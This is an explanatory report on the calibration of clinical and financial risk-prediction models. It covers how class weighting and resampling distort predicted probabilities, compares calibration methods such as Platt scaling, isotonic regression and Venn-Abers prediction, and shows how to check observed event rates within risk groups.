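Two of the other datasets may also fit the formula, although they look like exceptions at first. In the sepsis data, balancing gave positive intercepts of 2.53 and 2.54. The analysis seems to treat survival as the event. Because 92.6% of the patients survived, balancing gives the event a weight below 1, and the formula gives an intercept of +2.53. In the data on cardiovascular death, the model trained on the original data already had an intercept of −3.30. Balancing would produce an intercept of about −3.4 at the stated event rate of 3.2%, so the training procedure may have weighted the events even though this isn't listed as a correction.

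Class weights used in training can harm calibration as much as resampling does. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to a US telephone survey, where the base rate was 5.7%. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed rates over bins of scores. It was 0.234 to 0.291, or 23 to 29 percentage points, for the models trained with class weights.

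These models had slopes between 0.91 and 1.20, as expected from a nearly pure shift. Refitting two of them without weights lowered the ECE to 0.0031 and 0.0019. Two other models, originally fitted without weights, had an ECE of 0.010.

The electrocardiogram model described earlier shows the same pattern. Its raw scores were far too high on average, but its slope was 1.06, so their spread was nearly right. Ozek and colleagues attribute the excess to the copied events and class weights they used in training.

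### When the shift is uneven

The formula describes a model that has enough data to fit the weighted data perfectly and does so. In real models, the shift can be larger or smaller than the formula gives. Goto calls the gap between the intended and the actual shift "odds-shift slippage".

Giving events more weight in training can make a flexible model overconfident as well as shift its scores. Suppose a leaf of a decision tree holds 20 training cases, one of them an event. Its score is 5% without weights and 20/(20 + 19) = 51% if events have a weight of 20. A leaf with 20 cases and no events scores 0% either way. If the true risk in both leaves is 5%, about a third of such leaves will have no events by chance (0.95²⁰ = 36%). Weighting then widens the gap between the scores of cases that have the same risk.

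Goto tested very large weights, from 78 to more than 8 million, on 2.5 million bank customer entries. A separate yes-or-no model for each of 24 products predicted whether the customer would add it. In the boosted-tree models, 16.6% of the weighted scores were stored as exactly 1.0. No later calibration can separate those cases, because they all have the same score.

Some training settings instead prevent the model from reaching the full shift. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and developers can cap how far each tree moves a score. Goto proves that with T trees, a learning rate η and a cap c, the shift on the logit scale cannot exceed T × η × c. With 60 trees, a learning rate of 0.05 and a cap of 1, the limit is 3.0, just enough for a weight of 20. A weight of 1,000 would need a shift of 6.9.

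Uneven shifts may explain why class weights did little harm to calibration in one study. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained random forests and gradient boosting models on five public datasets. Class weights raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. Liu attributes the harm to altering the training data rather than reweighting it.

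The heart-attack models are a counterexample to that conclusion. Liu grew each tree in the forests until its leaves held almost only events or almost only non-events, so the event rate in a leaf is nearly 0 or 1 whatever the weight. Four of the five datasets also had only 1.9 to 3.2 non-events per event, so even the full shift would have been modest.

The fifth dataset had 34 events among 2,417 cases, and undersampling raised its ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of too little data from the effect of shifting the event rate. A model that learned nothing from a balanced sample would give everyone a probability of about 50%, when the true rate was 1.4%.

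SMOTE changes the balance of events and non-events, but its artificial events also have a different distribution from the real ones, so dividing the odds by w does not undo its effect, as Liu found. In the undiagnosed-diabetes data of Andersen and colleagues, SMOTE made one automated model's scores far too extreme, cutting its calibration slope from 0.98 to 0.17, and lowered its AUC from 0.84 to 0.73.

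### Overconfident models

Overconfidence mostly comes from overfitting. A model that has fit chance patterns in its training data also uses them to score new cases, which pushes the scores too close to 0 or 1. More flexible models and smaller training sets increase the risk.

Gradient boosting is prone to this because each new tree corrects the remaining errors on the training cases. When Liu increased the number of boosting rounds from 10 to 500, the ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.125. Liu regards poor calibration as inherent to the algorithm, but other results suggest that it depends on settings and data. Liu used datasets of at most 8,000 cases and the same settings for all of them. Andersen and colleagues found a calibration slope of 0.96 in two different tasks for XGBoost trained on the original data.

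Deep neural networks have had a reputation for overconfidence since a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, *On calibration of modern neural networks*. Newer studies of medical data have found less of it. The neural network that Andersen and colleagues trained on 253,680 survey responses had a slope of 0.91, and TabPFN, a network pretrained for data in tables, had a slope of 0.96 on a much smaller dataset. The spread of the electrocardiogram model's scores was also close to right. These networks and tasks are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about very large networks.

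The text model in the dosing-error study was overconfident. Calibration raised some of its low scores and lowered some of its high ones. Platt scaling fits a straight line on the logit scale, so it can do both only if the line's slope is below 1. In the raw "very high" group, about 15% of trials had the event, and the model's Brier score implies the scores there were typically off by at least 42 percentage points.

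This model's scores most likely piled up in "low" because of a mixture of overfitting and the rarity of the event. Extra weight on events cannot be the cause, because it pushes scores upwards. Many of the "low" classifications were also correct, since 59% of the trials were still "low" after calibration.

### Timid models

An underconfident model gives risky cases scores that are too low and safe cases scores that are too high. Averaging many models can cause this. An average is near 0 only if nearly all the models give scores near 0, and a few higher scores are enough to pull it towards the middle.

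Carriero and colleagues found this in two algorithms designed for rare events, both of which combine many models trained on undersampled data. At an event rate of 20%, their calibration slopes were 1.52 and 2.31, so the predicted risks were too close together. Their intercepts were −1.27 and −1.30, close to the −1.39 that the formula gives for balanced data, so the predicted risks were also too high overall.

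Strong regularisation, which penalises a model for relying heavily on any predictor, also pulls predictions towards the average. Label smoothing, a common technique for neural networks, replaces the outcomes 0 and 1 in training with values such as 0.05 and 0.95. A network that learned those values perfectly would give a case with no risk a score of 5%, and a case with a 6% risk a score of 10.4%. With cut-offs at 2%, 5% and 10%, its "low" and "moderate" groups would be empty because no case would score below 5%.

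When scores are far too moderate, a cut-off can flag many patients who don't have the outcome. Kyung, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality …*, examined a smartphone system's scores for 2,000 emergency department visits in South Korea. The AUC for death within 24 hours was 0.9994, but the calibration slope was 5.62. At the chosen cut-off of 10%, the system flagged all 189 patients who died and another 501 who did not.

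On the paper's fitted curve, a raw score of 10% corresponds to a real risk of about 0.01%, and a raw score of about 29% corresponds to a real risk of 10%. The curve was fitted to the same 2,000 visits, so these figures may not hold elsewhere. The paper also warns that the near-perfect ranking may reflect illness that was already obvious when the measurements were taken.

The constant a′ in the slope regression is the logit of the risk at a score of exactly 50%, not the calibration intercept. In the study, a′ was +2.88, which corresponds to a risk of about 95%. The calibration intercept was −0.60, meaning that the scores were too high overall. Someone who mistook a′ for the intercept would conclude that the scores were much too low.

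The type of model doesn't reliably predict whether its scores will be overconfident or underconfident. Andersen and colleagues trained a random forest to predict low blood sugar in intensive care, and its slope was 0.11, which is extremely overconfident, although averaging many trees might be expected to make a forest underconfident. Part of the reason may be that when every tree gives a case 0, the average is 0 and its logit is minus infinity, so the slope depends on the small number the analyst substitutes for 0.

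### The case for weighting

Developers give events extra weight because a model trained on the original data often finds almost none of them at a cut-off of 0.5. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, the typical such model flagged none of the cases with the event in simulations with a 1% event rate (median sensitivity 0%). In the ovarian data, models trained without balancing found about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. After balancing, the models found 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and cleared 74% to 78% of the benign ones.

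Lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave the unbalanced models about the same results as balanced weighting. With a balanced weight, the weighted score p′ is at least 50% exactly when the unweighted score p is at least the base rate, so the two cut-offs select the same cases. A cut-off of 50% on calibrated risks makes sense only if a missed event is as harmful as a false alarm, which is seldom true for cancer.

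Balancing also makes the models unsuitable for any other cut-off. If doctors referred women for specialist surgery at a predicted risk of 30% or more, using the balanced models' probabilities would do more harm than referring nobody, as measured by net benefit.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review and benchmark that compares SMOTE with no resampling on many datasets and learning algorithms. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of the comparisons by G-mean, which combines sensitivity and specificity at a cut-off, but in only 49.7% by AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off. For random forests and gradient boosting, choosing a better cut-off without resampling gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE, by a median of about 0.04.

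In the electrocardiogram study, Ozek and colleagues retrained their model without class weights and kept the cut-off at 0.45. Sensitivity fell from 81.2% to 73.7%, which seems to favour weighting, but most of that loss would be expected when scores fall and the cut-off stays the same. The share of healthy patients correctly cleared rose from 81.0% to 85.7%, and the AUC changed little, from 0.878 to 0.874.

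Weighting and resampling sometimes improve the ranking itself, which changing the cut-off cannot do. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of support vector machines from 0.857 to 0.900 and that of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles, which seem to gain less. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues with a 2% event rate, balancing helped support vector machines and random forests but made XGBoost rank worse.

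In Andersen and colleagues' data, the clearest gain from undersampling was in a forest trained on 3.7 million measurements to predict low blood sugar. Its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. A hospital would have to calibrate the new scores before using them to sort patients into groups with stated risks.

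## How are scores turned into calibrated probabilities?

Every calibration method uses past cases with known outcomes to learn a map from raw scores to probabilities. These maps have anywhere from one parameter to hundreds, and the larger ones need far more events to fit.

### Three sets of cases

The analyst needs one set of cases to train the classifier, another to fit the calibration map and a third to test the result. The analyst can't fit the map to the training cases, because the classifier has already learned their outcomes. A forest of fully grown trees scores most of its training events near 1 and most of its non-events near 0, so a map fitted to those scores would find little to correct. The forest makes many more mistakes on new cases, and the map would do little to correct its probabilities there.

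The third set is needed because a map usually performs better on the data it was fitted to than on new data. Kyung and colleagues fitted a two-parameter map to their 2,000 emergency visits and evaluated it on the same visits. The Brier score fell from 0.0212 to 0.0043 for death within 24 hours, and from 0.0440 to 0.0132 for unplanned admission to intensive care. They call this "apparent performance" and recommend a test on separate patients. A two-parameter map has little room to overfit 2,000 visits, so much of the gain may well be real. But 186 of the 189 deaths fell in the riskiest tenth of visits, so the slope depends on the few patients whose scores overlapped with those of the other outcome, and it could be quite different in another sample.

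Hêche and colleagues tuned their models on the same trials they used to fit the calibration maps, which is a small compromise, but they tested on separate trials.

Setting cases aside for calibration leaves fewer to train the classifier. Liu held out 30% of the training data to calibrate models trained with SMOTE. Platt scaling lowered their average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021, compared with 0.052 for models trained without resampling. The SMOTE models' AUC fell from 0.867 before calibration to 0.848 after it. Liu calls the loss in AUC negligible, but this is relative to the models trained without resampling, which had an AUC of 0.850.

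Researchers with few cases can instead use every case for both fitting and testing. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), a study of cancer survival models, Ghawami split the patients into five parts, or folds. For each fold, Ghawami fitted the map on predictions for the other four and tested it on that fold, so no map was tested on patients used to fit it.

### Undoing a known weight

If developers gave each event a weight w in training, the raw odds are about w times too high, and the remedy is to divide them by w. For a raw score p′, the corrected probability is

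p = p′ / (p′ + w(1 − p′)).

With w = 20, a raw score of 0.51 becomes 0.51/(0.51 + 20 × 0.49) = 0.05. The same formula corrects scores from a classifier trained on undersampled data that kept one in every w non-events.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, propose a "plug-in" correction of this kind for models trained on artificially balanced data. They tested it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUC.

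The correction needs no extra outcome data, which helps when events are scarce, but it is exact only if the model fits the reweighted data perfectly. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, simulated cases with known risks and gave them the scores of several hypothetical models trained on undersampled data. In one set-up, with an average risk of 2.1%, the correction recovered the true risks exactly when the model was perfect. Its root mean square error was 1.3 percentage points when the model's scores were too close to 50%, and 5.7 points, almost three times the average risk, when they were too extreme. Platt scaling, fitted to 100,000 cases, had errors of 0.1 and 0.3 points for the same two models.

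According to *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), the correction formula is unsuitable for random forests trained on undersampled data. The average corrected risk should be about the base rate whatever the forest's settings, but it changes with settings such as how many predictors the forest considers at each split.

### Changing the intercept only

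An analyst who doesn't know w, or doubts that the model shifted by exactly that much, can estimate the calibration intercept from past outcomes and add it to the logit of every score. Every cut-off then moves by the same distance on the logit scale, and cases with different scores still get different probabilities.

Adding only an intercept works well when the scores are just shifted, but not when their spread is wrong. In the emergency-department study, adding the intercept turns a raw score of 10% into a risk of 5.7%, while using both a slope and an intercept gives about 0.01%.

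### Platt scaling

Platt scaling also estimates a slope. It fits the regression that defines the calibration slope and uses the fitted line as the map:

logit p = β + α × logit s.

The analyst picks the α and β that minimise the log loss on the calibration cases. The log loss adds −ln p for each event and −ln(1 − p) for each non-event, where p is the predicted risk. An event therefore adds 0.69 if p was 50% and 4.6 if p was 1%.

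In the earlier example, 500 cases have a true risk of 3% and 500 have a true risk of 20%, but the overconfident model scores them 0.45% and 23%. The best-fitting values are α = 0.5 and β = −0.78. The logit of 0.45% is −5.4, and −0.78 + 0.5 × (−5.4) = −3.48, which is the logit of 3%. The same calculation converts 23% to 20%.

John Platt designed the method for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number. When a classifier's scores already lie between 0 and 1, the formula can use either the score s or its logit, and software often hides this choice. Some programs, including the widely used scikit-learn library, use s itself. Phelps and colleagues prove that this version cannot calibrate a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly, while the logit version can. In the simulation with an average risk of 2.1%, the error was 0.31 percentage points without logits and 0.02 with them.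 The version without logits suits models that push their scores towards 50% along an S-shaped curve.

The version without logits can also distort the risk groups. Since s must be between 0 and 1, the calibrated risks have a floor and a ceiling. With β = −5 and α = 6, for example, they run from 0.7% to 73%, so a "very low" group under 0.5% would be empty even if some cases were safer than that.

Platt scaling gives different probabilities to cases with different scores, provided the score is useful. But it assumes one shape of curve, and more data doesn't help if that shape is wrong. In the simulation with an average risk of 11% and scores that were too extreme, the logit version was off by 0.88 points after fitting on 100,000 cases and by 0.87 after fitting on a million. Replacing the straight line with a smooth flexible curve cut these errors to 0.26 and 0.17. Phelps and colleagues recommend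 the flexible version when it is unclear whether the straight line fits.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling fits only a slope, dividing the logit of each score by a number T, called the temperature. T above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and T below 1 pushes them away. In *CalArena*, a large comparison of calibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) describe it as probably the most widely used method. It is popular for neural networks that choose among many classes.

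Temperature scaling is a poor choice for rare events because it always leaves a score of 50% at 50%. If a weight of 20 has raised a true risk of 5% to a raw score of 51%, no temperature can bring it below 50%. For the overconfident model above, the best-fitting temperature is 1.25, which gives risks of 1.3% and 28% where the true ones are 3% and 20%. With cut-offs at 2%, 5% and 10%, the cases with a true risk of 3% would wrongly stay in the group below 2%.

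### Isotonic regression by hand

Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. Among all maps that meet this condition, it finds the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration cases. The standard algorithm for this is pool-adjacent-violators. The table illustrates it on ten invented cases, four of them events, and also gives the results of Platt scaling on logits and of histogram binning with five bins of equal width.

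| Case | Raw score | Event | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | no | 13% | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.08 | no | 20% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.15 | yes | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.22 | no | 32% | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.31 | yes | 37% | 40% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.38 | no | 41% | 40% | 33% |
| 7 | 0.47 | no | 46% | 40% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.59 | yes | 52% | 50% | 50% |
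| 9 | 0.72 | no | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.88 | yes | 72% | 100% | 100% |

The algorithm starts with each case in its own block, with a rate of 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. It then goes through the blocks from the lowest score to the highest. Whenever a block has a lower rate than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block their joint event rate.

1. Cases 1 and 2 both have a rate of 0, so nothing changes.
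2. Case 3 has a rate of 1 and case 4 a rate of 0, which is a fall. Merging them gives a block with a rate of 1/2.
3. Case 5 (rate 1) is higher than 1/2, so it stays separate. Case 6 (rate 0) is lower than case 5, so those two merge into a block with a rate of 1/2.
4. Case 7 (rate 0) is lower still. Adding it to cases 5 and 6 gives 1/3, which is now below the 1/2 of cases 3 and 4. All five merge, with 2 events among them and a rate of 2/5.
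5. Cases 8 and 9 merge to 1/2. Case 10 stays alone with a rate of 1.

The result is a staircase with four steps, at 0%, 40%, 50% and 100%. A new case with a score of 0.35 gets 40%.

Isotonic regression sets each step to the observed event rate among the calibration cases on that step. For example, the 40% step comes from five cases, two of which had the event. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the method as histogram binning that learns its own bins, and points out that it is perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit it. A test on the same cases would therefore always show perfect calibration, however bad the map was.

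### Ties, empty groups and certain predictions

Isotonic regression usually produces far fewer distinct probabilities than there were scores. An example in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) has ten distinct values. If no fitted probability lies between two cut-offs, the risk group between them is empty. With cut-offs at 2%, 5% and 10%, the staircase above puts two cases in the low group, eight in the very high group and none in between.

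Isotonic regression usually produces more steps when the calibration data contain more events. In the dosing-error study, the isotonic map for XGBoost was fitted on validation trials with 285 events and left at least 896 test trials in each group. A long step near a cut-off still makes the group sizes sensitive to small changes in the calibration data. If 900 cases share a risk of 4.9%, one or two more events in those data could raise the whole step above 5% and move all 900 from "moderate" to "high". Platt scaling would move only the cases near the cut-off.

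The end steps are more dangerous. If the lowest-scoring calibration cases include no events, their step is exactly 0%, and if the highest-scoring cases are all events, their step is exactly 100%. In the example, case 10 gets 100% based on a single event. The 0% for cases 1 and 2 is based on only two non-events, which would occur by chance about 5% of the time even if the true risk were 78%. If a later case with a predicted risk of 0% has an event, the total log loss is infinite.

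Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, measured how often this kind of error occurs. They trained XGBoost on 15 datasets and compared its raw scores with scores calibrated by isotonic regression and Platt scaling, each fitted on separate cases. Their measure adds 1/(1 − confidence) for every wrong prediction and divides the sum by the number of cases. A wrong prediction made with 50% confidence adds 2, and one made with 99% confidence adds 100. Calibrated predictions average about 1, and they call a result risky if it exceeds 1 by more than one standard deviation.

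| Scores | Risky datasets (of 15) | Above 1 by three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6 | 2 |
| Isotonic regression | 11 | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 3 | 0 |

About 16% of calibrated models would land above the one-deviation line by chance, or two to three datasets in 15, so the result for Platt scaling is about what calibrated predictions would give. Chance can't explain the ten datasets in the last column for isotonic regression. The measure does not translate directly into event risk, because it concerns confidence in the predicted class and five of the datasets have more than two classes. For a yes-or-no event, though, a wrong prediction made with near-certainty means that either the event happened when its predicted risk was almost zero, or it didn't happen when its predicted risk was near 100%.

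Capping the risks keeps the log loss finite, but the choice of cap is arbitrary. Phelps and colleagues, for example, replaced 0 and 1 with 0.00001 and 0.99999. Centred isotonic regression places each step's value at the middle of the step and joins these points with straight lines. This removes most ties, although flat stretches can remain at the two ends, where the zeros and ones are.

### Histogram binning

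Histogram binning is the simplest method that learns a curve of any shape. The analyst divides the scores into bins, usually of equal width or with equal numbers of cases, and gives every case in a bin that bin's observed event rate. Cases in the same bin are tied, as in isotonic regression, but the rates can also fall as scores rise. In the table, case 9 is alone in its bin and had no event, so a score of 0.72 gets a risk of 0%, while a score of 0.03 gets 33%. Such reversals can put the riskier of two cases in the safer group. Bins with equal numbers of cases make reversals less likely but don't rule them out.

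A hospital that prints each risk group's past event rate beside its label is using the same method, with the risk groups as bins.

### Beta calibration and Venn-Abers prediction

Beta calibration gives Platt scaling separate slopes for the two ends of the scale:

logit p = a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s) + c.

In beta calibration, the first term has the most effect on scores near 0 and the second on scores near 1. If a = b, the formula is Platt scaling on logits. If the scores are already calibrated, a = b = 1 and c = 0 leave them unchanged. The fitting procedure requires a non-decreasing map, so raising a score never lowers its calibrated probability.

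Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the case were a non-event and once as if it were an event. The two resulting probabilities, p₀ and p₁, form a range, and p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) combines them into one number. Suppose a new case scores 0.05 in the ten-case example. It joins the bottom step and gets 0% if added as a non-event, while successive merges give it 3/7, or 43%, if added as an event. The combined risk is 30%, where plain isotonic regression would have given 0%. With only ten calibration cases, a wide range and a cautious number are reasonable. With more cases, the range narrows and the result approaches plain isotonic regression without reaching exactly 0 or 1.

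### How the methods did in tests

Berta and colleagues compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each using one trained model on one dataset. They fitted each method on validation cases, measured its Brier score on test cases, and counted how many other methods it beat. Three methods performed best for yes-or-no outcomes: Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration, and a version of Platt scaling with an added squared term. All three fit smooth curves on the logit scale. Smooth methods generally beat binned ones, and centred isotonic regression beat standard isotonic regression. Binned methods did well on ECE, which also uses bins, but they often worsened the Brier score because they gave the same probability to cases that the model had scored differently.

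Calibration did not always help. In 832 experiments with older models such as XGBoost and random forests, no method consistently beat the uncalibrated scores, and Platt scaling without logits made them worse. In 13 experiments with image classifiers, more than 80% of the methods beat the uncalibrated scores.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, applied five of the methods to 21 kinds of classifier and ranked them differently. Venn-Abers prediction lowered the log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. Beta calibration helped in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in 50%. In *CalArena*, Venn-Abers prediction barely improved on raw scores for tabular data. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of metric. The log loss has no upper limit on the penalty for a near-certain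 mistake, and the main strength of Venn-Abers prediction is avoiding such mistakes. By the Brier score, isotonic regression did nearly as well as the best method in Manokhin and Grønhaug's study too, with an improvement of 3.7% against 4.1%.

Both studies suggest checking whether a model needs calibration. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, the strongest models, such as CatBoost and TabICL, seldom improved with calibration. The researchers took the calibration cases out of the training data, so the losses may come partly from the smaller training set and not from the calibration maps.

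*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) shows that training a score first and calibrating it later can reduce accuracy unless the score ranks cases in the order of their true risks, because calibration assigns the same probability to all cases with the same score.

The cancer study tested calibration where events were few. Ghawami trained three models to predict survival from tissue images and gene activity in 1,004 people with breast cancer, of whom 149 died or had the outcome under study during follow-up. In each of the five folds, a statistical test compared predicted and observed survival at the time by which half of the events had occurred. The table shows how many folds failed the test.

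| Model | Before calibration | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurvPath | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| MCAT | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| MMP | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Ghawami attributes the failure of isotonic regression to overfitting, since each calibration map was fitted to only about 360 cases, of which roughly 60 would have been events. With so few events in each fold, passing the calibration test is also weak evidence of good calibration, because the test could easily miss moderate errors.

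### How many events each method needs

None of these studies tried to find the smallest workable number of events, but a short calculation gives a rough idea. When an event is rare, the uncertainty of its observed rate depends mainly on the number of events, k. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√k of the observed rate on either side. With 10 events that is 62%, so if the observed rate is 5%, the true rate could be from 2% to 8%. With 100 events it is 20%, which narrows the range to 4% to 6%.

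Changing only the intercept uses all the events to estimate one number, so 100 events are enough to give the odds to within about a fifth. Platt scaling and beta calibration also use all the events, but their slopes depend on how the events are spread over the scores, so a few hundred are safer. Isotonic regression and histogram binning estimate each step only from the events inside it. Having 100 events in each step around three cut-offs, enough for reliable estimates, would take roughly 500 to 1,000 events in total.

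The evidence roughly fits this estimate. In the cancer study, about 60 events were too few for isotonic regression. In the dosing-error study, 285 events were enough for both Platt scaling and isotonic regression to put every group's event rate within its stated range, though the ranges were wide. In the simulations by Phelps and colleagues, the best choice depended on the shape of the error as well as the number of events. When the scores were too extreme for a straight line to correct, Platt scaling on logits did better than isotonic regression with about 2,000 events but worse with about 11,000. When a straight line was the right shape, isotonic regression was still eight times as far off as Platt scaling with 110,000 events.

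| Events available to fit the map | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| None | Undo the known weight, if the model is close to a logistic regression |
| Fewer than about 100 | Change the intercept only |
| About 100 to 1,000 | Platt scaling on logits, or beta calibration |
| Several thousand | A smooth flexible curve, or isotonic regression with a check on its end steps |

These are rules of thumb, and they apply to the number of non-events when events outnumber non-events. A hospital with only a handful of new events would usually do better to adjust the intercept of an existing calibration map than to fit a new map.

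### Aiming at one cut-off

Some systems use a score for a single decision. If doctors offer statins above a ten-year risk of 7.5%, patients with predicted risks of 40% and 60% get the same offer, so confusing those two risks doesn't affect the decision. Mishra and colleagues prove that, among all order-preserving maps of a score that rises with risk, net benefit is highest exactly when the calibrated score is correct at the cut-off. For this decision, such a map only changes which raw score corresponds to the cut-off. If that raw score is too low, doctors treat people whose expected harm exceeds their expected benefit, and if it is too high, they leave out people who would benefit.

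Ordinary Platt scaling fits a line to all the cases, so cases far from 7.5% can pull the line away from the truth there. Mishra and colleagues therefore give each case a weight that depends on how close it is to the cut-off R:

weight = exp(−(o − R)²/λ).

Here o is a smoothed observed event rate for cases with similar scores, and λ sets how quickly the weight falls as o moves away from R. With R = 7.5% and λ = 0.01, a case where o is 7.5% has a weight of 1, a case at 17.5% has 0.37, and a case at 37.5% has almost 0. The weighting makes the map less precise because the fit uses less data, equivalent to 30% of the cases if the average weight is 0.3.

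Their other method limits the search to intercepts and slopes that give the highest possible net benefit. When they applied both methods to the American heart-risk calculator in a multi-ethnic group of patients, each had a higher estimated net benefit than existing methods. They recommend the constrained method when only the one decision matters, and the weighted method when accuracy matters over a range, such as 5% to 10%.

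Analysts can check in advance whether either method is worth using. They compute the net benefit at every possible cutoff on the raw scores, weighing benefit against harm at a fixed 7.5% risk threshold, and find the maximum. If the net benefit with Platt scaling is already within one standard error of that maximum, a specialised method can improve on it only slightly.

For four groups with cut-offs at 2%, 5% and 10%, an analyst could give full weight to cases with estimated risks between about 1% and 12% and much less to the rest. The group labels would then be as accurate as the data allow, but the probabilities inside the "very high" group could be far off, so a doctor shouldn't take an estimate of 30% there at face value.

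## Does a group's predicted risk match its observed event rate?

An analyst checks a set of risk groups by scoring new cases, waiting for the outcomes and comparing them with the predictions for each group. The comparison fits in a small table, but researchers sometimes publish only part of it.

### The basic table

For each group, the table needs the number of cases, the number of events, the mean predicted risk, the observed event rate and an interval around that rate. Oliveira's draft textbook *Risk Analytics* (2026) gives most of these for 6,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan that were kept out of model training, where the event is a default in the following month.

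| Group | Accounts | Defaults | Mean predicted risk | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 10%) | 1,807 | 116 | 7.0% | 6.4% | 5.4% to 7.6% |
| Moderate (10% to 20%) | 2,186 | 337 | 14.2% | 15.4% | 14.0% to 17.0% |
| High (20% to 40%) | 1,061 | 283 | 28.4% | 26.7% | 24.1% to 29.4% |
| Very high (over 40%) | 946 | 587 | 62.7% | 62.1% | 58.9% to 65.1% |

The default counts come from multiplying the number of accounts by Oliveira's rounded rates, so they may be off by one or two. The intervals use these counts.

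The mean predicted risk is the average of the individual predictions in a group, so it can differ from the midpoint of the group's range. The low group's midpoint is 5%, but its accounts average 7.0%. All four mean predictions lie inside the intervals, so the table shows no clear sign of miscalibration. The predictions are raw scores from a gradient boosting model. Oliveira also tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression, but neither improved the Brier score or the expected calibration error.

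### An interval around the observed rate

An observed rate varies by chance, and the interval shows by how much. The Wilson interval works well for rare events. With n cases, an observed rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

In the dosing-error study, 22 of the 3,547 trials in the calibrated low group had the event, so p = 0.00620.

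1. z² is 3.84, so z²/n = 0.00108 and z²/2n = 0.00054.
2. The centre of the interval is (0.00620 + 0.00054)/1.00108 = 0.00674.
3. The sum under the root is 0.00000174 + 0.00000008, and its square root is 0.00135.
4. The half-width is 1.96 × 0.00135/1.00108 = 0.00264.
5. The limits are 0.00674 ± 0.00264, or 0.41% and 0.94%.

The whole interval lies below the group's 2% cut-off, so chance is unlikely to explain why the observed rate did too. But Hêche and colleagues don't report the group's mean predicted risk. The model may have predicted an average of 0.6% or 1.5% for these trials, and the label would be correct either way.

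The simpler formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 0.36% to 0.88% here. It fails when a group has no events, because the interval then runs from 0 to 0, implying certainty that the risk is zero. For such a group, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), which is 8.6% for 41 cases and 0.9% for 421.

### Rates that rise, rates in range and rates that match

Event rates that rise from group to group show only that the score ranks cases in a useful order. *Dynamic risk prediction of physical fitness failure in college students* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used random forests to predict which of 4,006 students at a Chinese university would fail a fitness test in their fourth year. The students were divided into thirds by predicted risk. The table shows the predictions made after the third year.

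| Group | Students | Failures | Mean predicted risk | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low | 421 | 0 | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Women, medium | 420 | 9 | 27.7% | 2.1% |
| Women, high | 420 | 51 | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| Men, low | 915 | 12 | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| Men, medium | 915 | 61 | 33.6% | 6.7% |
| Men, high | 915 | 405 | 69.1% | 44.3% |

The rates rise for both sexes, but every prediction is too high. The same is true of the predictions made after the first and second years.

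Class weights are a more likely cause of the gap in the lowest group of women than the rarity of failure, which is the explanation Lu and colleagues give. Only 4.8% of women failed, but rarity can't be the whole reason, because 17.4% of men failed and the predictions for men were also far too high. The forest for women gave each failure about 20 times the weight of a pass. Dividing the predicted odds by 20 turns the three predictions for women into roughly 0.6%, 1.9% and 5.5%. The first two are close to the observed rates, but the third is too low, which fits the calibration slope of 1.76 that Lu and colleagues report.

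A stricter check is whether each group's observed rate lies between its cut-offs. The obstetric model in *Timing of delivery in a high-risk obstetric population* predicts whether a woman will give birth within seven days. The table for its 3,012 women has five groups, and all five observed rates are in range. One group covers predictions from 20% to 49.9%, and 41.2% of its 952 women gave birth within the week. That rate would be in range whether the group's mean prediction was 25% or 45%.

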